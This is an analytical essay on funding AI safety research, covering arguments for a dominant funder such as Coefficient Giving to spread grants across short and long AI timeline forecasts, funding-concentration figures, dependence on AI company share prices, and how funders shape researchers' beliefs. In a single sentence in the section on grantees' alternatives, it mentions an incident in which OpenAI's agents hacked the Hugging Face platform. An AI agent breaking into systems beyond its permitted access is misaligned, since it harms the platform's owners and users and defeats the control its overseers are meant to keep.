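# Dominant Funders, Field Beliefs and the Case for Spreading Bets across AI Forecasts

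## The argument and its premises

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Its largest philanthropic backer by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some researchers and funders expect very capable AI within two or three years, while others don't expect it for decades, and the work worth funding differs a good deal between the two cases.

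Suppose a very large funder's best guess is that AI will arrive soon. One applicant wants money to write detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. Another wants to interest high-school students in AI safety, which can't help until those students finish their studies and find jobs. Going by its forecast alone, the funder would naturally reject the second applicant. But there is an argument that it should fund some work of this kind anyway, because its choices shape what researchers believe and which organisations stay open.

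### Timelines, credences and bets

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People often give a single year, but they usually have a wide probability distribution in mind. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but his 80% interval extends past 2050, so even he gives a real probability to such AI arriving late.

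A credence is the probability someone assigns to a claim. A bet, here, is money committed to work that is useful mainly if a given forecast is right. A funder's bets need not match its credences. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. Those are fairly long timelines. But in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a public challenge to Open Philanthropy's record, Karnofsky recalls spending significant time on what the organisation should do if it had ten years, or five, or three. He thought a 10% credence was enough to justify urgent action.

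Someone might bet against their own median forecast because the likelihood of a scenario is only half of the calculation. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research group Forethought multiplies the probability of each scenario by "leverage", meaning the good that a given strategy would do if that scenario came true. Planning with existing techniques has the most leverage if AI comes soon. Outreach to high-school students has far more leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than if that happens by the end of 2027.

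Some work loses little of its expected value when timelines shorten. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at 20%. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had if transformative AI were not a concern.

### The case for backing one forecast

A risk-neutral funder cares only about the average amount of good its money will do, and is indifferent to how widely the possible results are spread around that average. For such a funder the case for concentration is simple arithmetic. Take a funder with a 70% credence that AI comes soon, and suppose that each million dollars buys the following amounts of good (the units and figures are invented):

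| Each $1 million spent on | If AI comes soon (70%) | If AI comes late (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work suited to short timelines | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Work suited to long timelines | 1 | 12 | 4.3 |

With $100 million to give, backing only the first row yields 760 units on average, while dividing the money equally between the two rows yields 595. Each million moved from the first row to the second lowers the average by 3.3 units, so putting everything on the first row gives the highest average.

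Investors routinely diversify, so they find it strange that a philanthropist might not. Karnofsky explains the difference in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), which set out how Open Philanthropy divided its money. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, which is much worse than having a bad year. A philanthropist who backs the wrong project fails to do good with that money but suffers nothing worse, and so can take the gamble with the better average outcome. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the page that replaced the essay, repeats the point.

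The work with the highest average may not be the work suited to the most likely date. If the 12 in the table were 25, long-timeline work would win, 8.2 to 7.6, even though the funder still thinks AI will probably come soon. Real funders could face this situation. Forethought argues that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover have most leverage if AI arrives near the start of a two-to-ten-year window, while money has most leverage if AI arrives towards the end, because it takes time to build projects that can absorb large sums. A reply to Ord's essay makes a point in favour of short-timeline work, which tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while long-timeline work is less useful if AI comes early. Both points affect which work a risk-neutral funder should favour, but neither is a reason to split the money.

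### Why Coefficient Giving divides its money

Open Philanthropy nevertheless divided its money, and Coefficient Giving still does, a practice it calls worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable assumptions that favours a certain kind of giving. Coefficient Giving currently works with four, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals. These differ much more in causes and values than in forecasts. AI safety belongs to the catastrophic-risk worldview, so a funder could follow the policy faithfully and still base all its AI safety grants on one timeline. Each reason for the policy has to be checked separately to see whether it also applies to timelines.

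The premise of diminishing returns carries over best to AI forecasts. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, once a funder gives tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, so that one share of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 in any other. Putting all ten shares in the best one does 10 units, because ten times the money does twice the good. Putting one share in each does 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, an even spread does more good until the best worldview is nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepted that a funder should probably still give all the money to a worldview orders of magnitude better than its rivals.

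He thought mistaken estimates strengthened the case for spreading bets. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. A funder who spreads money evenly is certain to get the 1,000 units. A funder who concentrates on one worldview has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one and would then get only double that amount, so the average is a little over 200.

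This reasoning may be stronger for forecasts than it was for causes, because the gaps in value between the options look smaller. Karnofsky's leading example compared preventing the loss of a year of human life, at about $100, with giving a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life, at about one cent. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the second does 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter, it does none. No gap in the timelines literature is close to that size. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by 2027. That is only one component of leverage, and the others could widen the gap. Still, with differences of that order, even mild diminishing returns would give a large funder reason to spread its money somewhat.

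The next reason applies poorly to AI forecasts. Coefficient Giving draws its most compelling case from the claim in moral philosophy that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a shared scale. It concedes that this is controversial. Karnofsky derived a practical rule from it by imagining people with different values negotiating before they know who will end up rich. They might agree that whoever gets vastly more than the others will put some money into everyone's favourite cause. By the ten-for-two guess, the rich one would give up about half of the good they could have done by their own lights, and the others would be far better off than without the agreement. But two people who disagree about whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045 may share every value. They can measure success in the same units, and events will eventually show which of them was closer. They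 can't wait to find out, though, because, as Ord points out, the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us.

Another reason to spread bets is option value, the benefit of being able to change course. A funder with staff and contacts in several areas can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best. This argument applies reasonably well to AI timelines. If a funder lengthens its forecast in 2029, it will want a research community that someone started building years earlier, and Forethought notes that some of the work valuable on long timelines can't be delayed without loss.

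Neither text recommends that every donor divide their money. Karnofsky thought the practice made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors and donors with firmer convictions may reasonably keep to one area, but that dividing is attractive "at our scale" because it is uncertain and can support several worldviews. Scale matters in these passages because a big budget runs into diminishing returns and can make a difference in several places at once. What grantees come to believe is not part of this reasoning. The closest either text comes is Coefficient Giving's remark that a range of perspectives among its own staff guards against intellectual blind spots. Karnofsky did consider influence on outsiders, but as a benefit, because working in many causes would make Open Philanthropy useful to more donors and help it affect the wider conversation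 about philanthropy.

### The field-influence argument

The argument for spreading bets that starts from a funder's influence runs as follows.

1. One funder is dominant: it supplies so much of the field's money that many grantees, the people and organisations it pays, could not replace it.
2. The forecasts this funder bets on change what researchers believe.
3. Its bets decide which people and organisations survive.
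4. The uniformity that results is costly.
5. Splitting the funder's own budget across forecasts is a good remedy.

If all five premises hold, a dominant funder has a reason to back several forecasts even when one of them has the highest direct expected value. Direct expected value is the average good a grant does through the work it funds, excluding its effect on what others believe.

Premises 2 and 3 describe separate routes to the same result, and either would be enough for the argument. In the first, researchers change their minds. They may find the funder's reasons persuasive, or they may defer to the funder without checking its reasons. The second is selection, in which the mix of views in a field changes because some groups grow and others close, even though nobody has changed their mind. A funder that kept its grants secret would avoid most of the first effect, but the selection effect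 would remain in full.

No single work sets out all five premises. The argument here combines the views of several writers, some of whom would reject parts of it. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, comes nearest in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). His test for excessive concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left, and he thinks many of Coefficient Giving's grantees fail it. He says that one programme officer's decision can virtually settle whether an organisation survives, and that one funder's blind spots can become failures for everyone. He also describes strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient Giving would think, which at least hints at premise 2. But he writes about philanthropic money in general rather than AI timelines, and he disagrees with premise 5. He wants more large funders because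 he believes people in separate organisations hedge against one another's mistakes better than people in the same office. Lewars runs an advisory business and a small fund, and he tells readers to discount his case accordingly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, applies this worry to forecasts. He charges that Open Philanthropy's belief in long timelines controlled its funding and crowded out better beliefs, and he recalls its staff telling him that applicants should expect funding decisions to follow roughly those views. Former insiders dispute much of this. His complaint, though, is that the forecast was wrong, so a funder could answer it by switching to the right forecast, without splitting its money among several.

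Support for premise 4 comes from writing about science in general. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that if competition for grants makes a research community's viewpoints more alike, the community becomes more prone to confirmation bias and to blind spots that a more varied one would probably correct. The extreme case is usually called an epistemic monoculture, a field whose members rely on the same assumptions and sources and so tend to make the same mistakes. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) comes closest to endorsing premise 5. It recommends that science funders build diversity of methods and perspectives into and across their programmes, so that important findings get independent checks. Because that advice is for public research agencies and concerns diversity of approach, applying it to a private donor's bets on AI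 timelines requires a further inference.

The field-influence argument differs from ordinary caution. A risk-averse funder accepts a lower average in return for a narrower spread of outcomes. The funder in this argument still wants the highest average, but also counts some consequences that the table above left out. The two motives would also lead a small donor to different choices. A cautious donor with $10,000 might divide it between forecasts. A donor moved only by field influence would put all of it on the favourite, because $10,000 is too little to change a researcher's mind or determine whether an organisation survives.

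The argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns either. The table assumes that the hundredth million does as much good as the first. On that assumption, moving $10 million of the $100 million to long-timeline work loses 33 of the 760 units, a little over 4%. If that $10 million keeps a few groups running who would notice that the favoured forecast was going wrong, and if the chance of their noticing is worth more than 33 units, the funder should move it. Diminishing returns would separately strengthen the case for the same decision.

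The same example shows that premise 4 needs more than the possibility that the funder is wrong. The funder's 70% credence allows for a 30% chance that AI comes late, so the table already counts that possibility. Uniformity must also do some harm of its own, for instance by delaying the discovery of the error or by leaving nobody ready to act once it is discovered. That harm must exceed the direct good that the funder gives up by splitting its budget. How much influence a split budget has depends on the funder's share of the field, so a funder with a small share may give up the 4% for no benefit.

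## How concentrated AI safety funding is

Premise 1, that AI safety has a dominant funder, combines three things that don't always go together: the funder's share of all the money in the field, its share of a typical grantee's budget, and whether another funder could replace it. A funder with a tenth of the money might be the only possible backer of one institute, while one with half might be easy to replace if every grantee had other donors waiting.

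### Shares of philanthropic money

The fullest recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a small grantmaking platform and describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information. The shares below come from adding up the figures for the thirteen funders in its table.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
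|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| AISTOF | $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Seven others | $17M | 3% | $198M | 11% |
| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, for Dustin Moskovitz. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps and has about one full-time staff member.

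Coefficient Giving more than doubles its funding, but its share falls from 72% to 54% because the other twelve funders' combined total rises from $157 million to $852 million.

The 2025 figure is fairly reliable. It adds up the published grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave a narrower total for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Using $351 million lowers the 2025 share only to 69%. In the same post, Coefficient Giving said it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

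The 2026 figures for the other funders are shakier. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Without that $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page it has since taken down. Moskovitz also gives through other funders. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process. Counting that money with Coefficient Giving's brings the share to about 56%. So "somewhat over half" is a reasonable summary for 2026.

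Coefficient Giving itself accepts that funding is concentrated. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published weeks before the organisation changed its name from Open Philanthropy, described Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and added that "others can correct our blind spots". As an example, it said that Open Philanthropy had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that research.

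*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's count from October 2024, shows how large the gap was. Excluding grants for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. AISTOF gave only about $15 million in 2025, so it can't have filled much of that gap. The essay was also an appeal to donors. Open Philanthropy offered to advise them and claimed it could usually point them to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. An organisation seeking other donors has a motive to stress how much the field needs them, but less reason to volunteer its own mistakes, so the example of a mistake is more persuasive than the cost-effectiveness claim.

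### Whether grantees could find other money

There is less evidence about individual grantees' budgets. Coefficient Giving reported that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. A grantee at that limit can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures for each new dollar it gets from someone else. This preference suggests that the grantees' funding was not already varied.

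BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In September 2026 its chief executive said it had raised $71 million in total, of which that grant is 36%. Coefficient Giving has since made it a further grant, of unstated size.

Whether a grantee could replace its main funder depends mostly on the grantee's size. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, announced in 2026, is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is slightly more than the other funders in the table gave in total in 2025. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is getting more than $70 million over two years. For Redwood to pass Lewars's test at this level of spending with SFF as its new majority funder, SFF would need to spend more than a quarter of its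 2026 main round on Redwood. Macroscopic's biggest grants, at $15 million, would cover less than half of Redwood's funding for one year.

The OpenAI Foundation could afford to fund Redwood Research, but a group that investigates OpenAI can't comfortably rely on money tied to the company. Redwood's chief scientist recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

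A funder's suitability matters even more in policy work. Coefficient Giving explained in an essay that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. It also said that Good Ventures declines some promising opportunities, and gave certain conservative groups as an example of a possible poor fit. Those groups may not depend on Coefficient Giving at all, yet find few other funders that suit them.

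Most of the larger funders also don't take general applications and instead find grantees through their own research. According to Manifund, the six that accept applications expect to give about $142 million between them in 2026, or 8% of the total. That isn't much for an organisation trying to replace tens of millions of dollars at short notice.

A researcher who needs $50,000 is in a far better position. BlueDot makes small grants within days or weeks, and SFF gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for making quick grants. Manifund and Lightcone Commons also take applications. The choice is a little narrower than it looks, because BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's career-transition grants in September 2026, with funding from Coefficient Giving. Still, premise 1 looks weak for individuals and small projects but strong for large independent organisations.

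### Counting companies and governments

These figures exclude AI companies, which employ their own safety researchers, and governments, several of which have opened AI safety institutes. Some people object that once these are included, Open Philanthropy provided only a modest share of spending on technical safety research, meaning work on AI systems themselves rather than on policy or recruitment.

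They have a good case for 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical safety grants at $46 million that year. Estimates of company spending are very rough. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page useful only for orders of magnitude, gives $400–700 million for 2025, growing by 40–50% a year. That implies roughly $270–500 million in 2024, which would make Coefficient Giving's technical grants 8–15% of the combined total. In 2025 its technical grants rose to $157 million, which would be 18–28% of the combined total.

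Across all kinds of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 spending. Its share falls to between 28% and 38% when the total also includes the wiki's estimates for companies and its estimate of $100–200 million for governments.

The true share is probably higher, because the company estimate includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of events and grants in the field, counts this method as a safety topic only until it became standard practice. A company would now pay for it even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk.

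Governments have clearly become large funders of AI safety, but it is uncertain whether they now provide more than philanthropy. In the same dataset, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Britain's AI safety institute accounts for $159 million of the government money listed and ARIA, a British research agency, for $74 million, with smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. But the dataset includes only itemised grants and misses much philanthropy. Its total from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026 is about $335 million, while Coefficient Giving reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025 alone.

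Company and government money is also a poor substitute for a grant. A company's safety budget mainly pays its own staff. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, argues that outside researchers may feel freer to say that a company is acting irresponsibly, and that companies neglect research that doesn't suit their strengths. The fund raises money for outside research, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Governments do fund some outside research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, some of it from AI companies and philanthropists, and an American programme called AI Forge offers universities awards of about $1.5 million.

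Each count is useful for a different part of the argument. Researchers employed by companies don't depend on Coefficient Giving for their jobs, which limits how far its bets could make the whole field uniform. For independent organisations, the relevant share is still the one above half.

### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares. The index is 1 if one funder supplies everything and close to 0 if there are many small ones. It equals the chance that two dollars, each picked at random, came from the same funder. As an illustration, suppose that five funders supply 60%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of a field's money:

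0.60² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.405

If the largest funder splits into two independent funders with 30% each, the index drops to 0.225. But if both follow the same adviser, they will back the same projects and make the same mistakes. For this argument, they still count as one funder with 60%, so the effective index remains 0.405.

For the thirteen funders in Manifund's table, the index falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026. A field with three equal funders would also score 0.33. The 2026 figure is reliable only to the extent that the thirteen funders decide independently.

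There are reasons to doubt it. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was already advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and across all its causes it directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures. This advisory work will probably grow. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that she and Moskovitz are nearing the rate of giving needed to spend down their fortune, which has let Coefficient Giving take on more outside donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but must wait for a tiny number of advisers. Many of the people who could advise them work at Coefficient Giving, which on Manifund's estimates has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff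 working on AI safety at the thirteen funders, again about 54%.

Some people have also worked with more than one funder. The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme includes AISTOF's founder and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known timeline forecast.

Other evidence suggests that funders are more independent than they appear in the table. Coefficient Giving described Longview and AISTOF as advising donors independently of it, and the same people no longer distribute all of Moskovitz's money. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and the evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Yudkowsky, a public critic of Open Philanthropy's forecasts. But donors still make the final decision. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a published recommendation and said that its funders would not pay the rest of the grant. An index based on who owns the money would therefore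 differ from one based on who chooses the grants, and a funder's bets depend on both.

### The new AI wealth

Far larger sums may be coming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company has also put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion after three days of trading. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion more. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

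If the co-founders gave AI safety 1% of their pledge each year, that would be $1.12 billion, more than the table lists for Coefficient Giving in 2026. The index for 2026 would fall from 0.33 to 0.27 if they acted as one new funder, independent of the rest. If they instead followed Coefficient Giving's advice on every grant, the effective index would be 0.52, close to its 2025 level. Lewars and others argue for founding rival grantmakers partly because new donors may otherwise rely on existing ones.

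But much of the pledged money isn't available to spend yet. Anthropic's listing documents describe the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges aren't legally binding, their recipients are undecided, and the co-founders can't sell some of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, much of the money may sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing donations on. The Public Benefit Fund hasn't announced a timetable for its grants.

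AI safety may not receive much of the Public Benefit Fund's money. Anthropic has named AI's effects on jobs as a possible use for the fund, and says that much of its own safety research will continue inside the company.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are small relative to its wealth. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Its AI resilience programme, which includes AI safety, was finalising over $130 million of grants in June. The programme has three publicly named staff and no way for safety researchers to apply. The $250 million that Manifund expects from the Foundation in 2026 would be about 0.2% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

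Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the balance to shift. In July 2026 he predicted that his organisation would grow but would not play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). He may well be right by 2028, but the restrictions on selling shares make such a shift less likely in 2027, when organisations will still have to rely on their existing funders as they hire and plan.

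### A shared dependence on AI valuations

If the money arrives, the field will depend less on one funder but more on the AI industry. The new donors hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and several of the older ones did too. Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Its value therefore still affects how much they can give. Tallinn and Macroscopic, under its former name, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

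Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and SFF together account for 76% of the AI safety money expected in 2026. That is an upper limit on how much of their giving depends on these two companies, because their donors have other wealth and may have sold some of their shares. Still, it would be misleading to count them as four separate sources of money. Among the larger funders, the Astralis Foundation, which expects to mobilise around $100 million in 2026, deliberately takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

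These sums have already changed a lot with share prices. In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the co-founders' pledge at Anthropic's latest private price. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, about $150 billion when trading opened at $111.50 a share, and $118 billion by the end of the third day. The $32 billion fall over those three days is 17 times what all thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

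The field has lost a funder suddenly before. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety about $32 million in roughly six months in 2022. The exchange then collapsed, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money. Other funders remained then, but a slump in AI shares could shrink several large budgets at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, adds that outside scrutiny of the AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

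For a funder choosing between timelines, the timing of a slump matters as well as its size. Investors will probably pay most for AI companies when they expect powerful AI soon. If progress stalls and long timelines start to look right, those shares are likely to fall, and safety budgets with them. Money would then probably be shortest in the years when work on late AI mattered most. Share prices could also fall for other reasons, such as competition or high interest rates, and an AI company might stay very valuable without ever building transformative AI. To keep a research group going through a slump that came with longer timelines, a funder would need to have funded it several years in advance, or to hold wealth that doesn't rise and fall with AI shares.

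## How a funder's views reach the researchers it pays

According to premise 2, the forecasts a dominant funder bets on change what researchers believe. There is good evidence that funders change what researchers do, but much weaker evidence that they change what researchers believe, and the two are easy to confuse. If a funder offers money for two-year projects, some researchers who think AI is twenty years away will propose two-year projects without changing their forecasts. An outsider who read only the proposals would conclude that the whole field had adopted short timelines.

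A field copes better with a funder's mistaken forecast if its researchers privately kept a different one. They can act on their own forecast as soon as someone pays them to, while researchers who adopted the funder's would first have to change their minds again.

### Four routes of influence

A funder's views can reach researchers by at least four routes.

| Route | How it works | What would show it |
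|---|---|---|
| Deference | Researchers adopt the funder's forecast because they trust the funder | People move further towards a forecast when they learn that it is the funder's |
| Guessing | Applicants propose whatever they think the funder wants | The same applicant pitches differently to funders with different forecasts |
| Self-censorship | Grantees hide disagreement because they fear losing money | Grantees disagree more when nobody can identify them |
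| Agenda-setting | Calls for proposals and published reports steer attention to certain questions | Winners of a targeted grant change topic more than equally good applicants who missed out |

Researchers who defer to a funder adopt its views directly, but funding can also change beliefs indirectly. Someone who spends three years preparing for AI to arrive in 2028 has a motive to think the preparation was necessary. When a grantee keeps quiet about disagreeing with the funder, colleagues may take the silence for agreement and become more confident in the funder's view.

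People can't always tell whether an argument has persuaded them or they are deferring to whoever made it. A comment under the 2022 forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason and thinks they are responding to the reason, when they are just trusting the speaker.

Another commenter there suggested an experiment in which people estimate how likely some claim about AI is, see someone else's estimate, and then estimate again. The other person would sometimes be an expert and sometimes a layperson. A small change would make this a test of premise 2. Everyone would see the same forecast, but only half would be told that it comes from Coefficient Giving. If that half changed their estimates more, the funder's name would explain the difference. Comparing grantees with people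 who have never applied for a grant would then show whether needing the money adds to the effect.

### Whom people defer to on timelines

The most direct evidence on deference comes from a survey launched in the same post. The post's author suspected that everything the community knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people, and that everyone else was treating second-hand views as independent.

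Researchers can become overconfident if they treat forecasts from a shared source as independent. One rule for combining independent opinions is to multiply the odds. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AI arriving by some date at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2, and then meets two colleagues who also say 60%. Multiplying the three odds gives 27 to 8, or 77%. But if all three took their number from the same report, the researcher has learned nothing from the colleagues and should stay at 60%.

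In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The EA Forum is the main forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many AI safety researchers write on both sites. Respondents could name themselves. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy put the median date of transformative AI at about 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below these four. The order changed slightly when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

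The organisers also grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions. Their "Open Philanthropy cluster" contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. They said they meant nothing substantive by the name. The cluster's total is not a measure of the funder's influence, because Christiano's reputation came largely from his own research.

Even so, the field's largest funder employed two of the five most-named people. We would expect this if premise 2 were true, but also if Cotra had simply done the most thorough work. The post that launched the survey includes a model answer in which a person defers to Cotra "because she seems to have thought the most about it". The survey had no questions about why people deferred, or whether they received or wanted Open Philanthropy's money. If people with no interest in a grant named Cotra as often as grantees did, money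 would be a poor explanation.

The influence of money is also hard to separate from the influence of good arguments because Open Philanthropy paid for the arguments. It gave a staff member time to write a very long report on a question that few others had time to study. A funder can shape a field's beliefs this way even if no one flatters or fears it. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on whether people with different forecasts could get as much time to work on theirs.

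The survey shows a field with more than one opinion, though. One respondent later wrote that their timelines were heavily influenced by hearing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo had said five to seven years. Those forecasts are very different, and Kokotajlo had no grants to give. The same respondent admitted that they had probably been too eager to claim a view of their own, when they had absorbed much of it from the people around them. If other respondents did the same, the survey understates deference, though not necessarily deference to a funder.

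Anyone could take part, so the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone AI safety researchers. People who enjoy talking about timelines were presumably the most likely to answer. The survey also took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the names at the top might be quite different now, and nobody seems to have published a repeat.

### What applicants think the funder wants

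Open Philanthropy's own essay about its dealings with grantees provides evidence that applicants guess at what it wants. When its staff tell a grantee that some activity would be good, the grantee occasionally responds with a major proposal to do it, despite having good reasons to think it a bad idea. This is a clear example of a funder changing grantees' behaviour without changing their beliefs. Applicants have also taken casual interest as encouragement and put a lot of planning into projects that Open Philanthropy never seriously meant to fund.

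A funder has little reason to invent this about itself, so the admission is credible. But the essay covers every field Open Philanthropy worked in and isn't about forecasts. A grantee may add a workshop to please a programme officer without coming to believe that AI will arrive in 2030.

Open Philanthropy's remedies conflict with each other. It encouraged staff to label offhand thoughts as offhand and to tell grantees to trust their own judgement. It also required staff to get approval before expressing "strong interest" in a project, and it sometimes withheld how interested it was so that nobody would plan around it. Applicants have to guess what a funder wants if it doesn't tell them, but if it does, they can tailor their proposals to match. A funder that bets on one timeline faces one of these problems whether or not it discloses the bet, and if it keeps quiet, its grant list will reveal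 the bet fairly soon.

Some anecdotes go further, describing changed beliefs. An animal advocate who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism recalled an organisation that changed its strategy after at most three sentences of feedback from a funder. The advocate also recalled two leaders of other organisations who said they didn't fully grasp an argument but had moved heavily towards it because a funder believed it. Both leaders were deferring in the strict sense, and they then made important decisions on that basis. However, the advocate gave no names and called the whole account extremely low-confidence.

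The head of another charity, which gets only a minority of its money from effective altruism, found these stories bizarre and could hardly think of a case where they would defer to a funder who knew less about the work than they did. In their experience, large charities move into whatever work donors will pay for but don't come to regard the donor as an authority. AI safety is probably more like the advocate's field. Its main funder has employed people who publish influential research, and grantees read that research, so they may see a programme officer more as a senior colleague than as a source of money.

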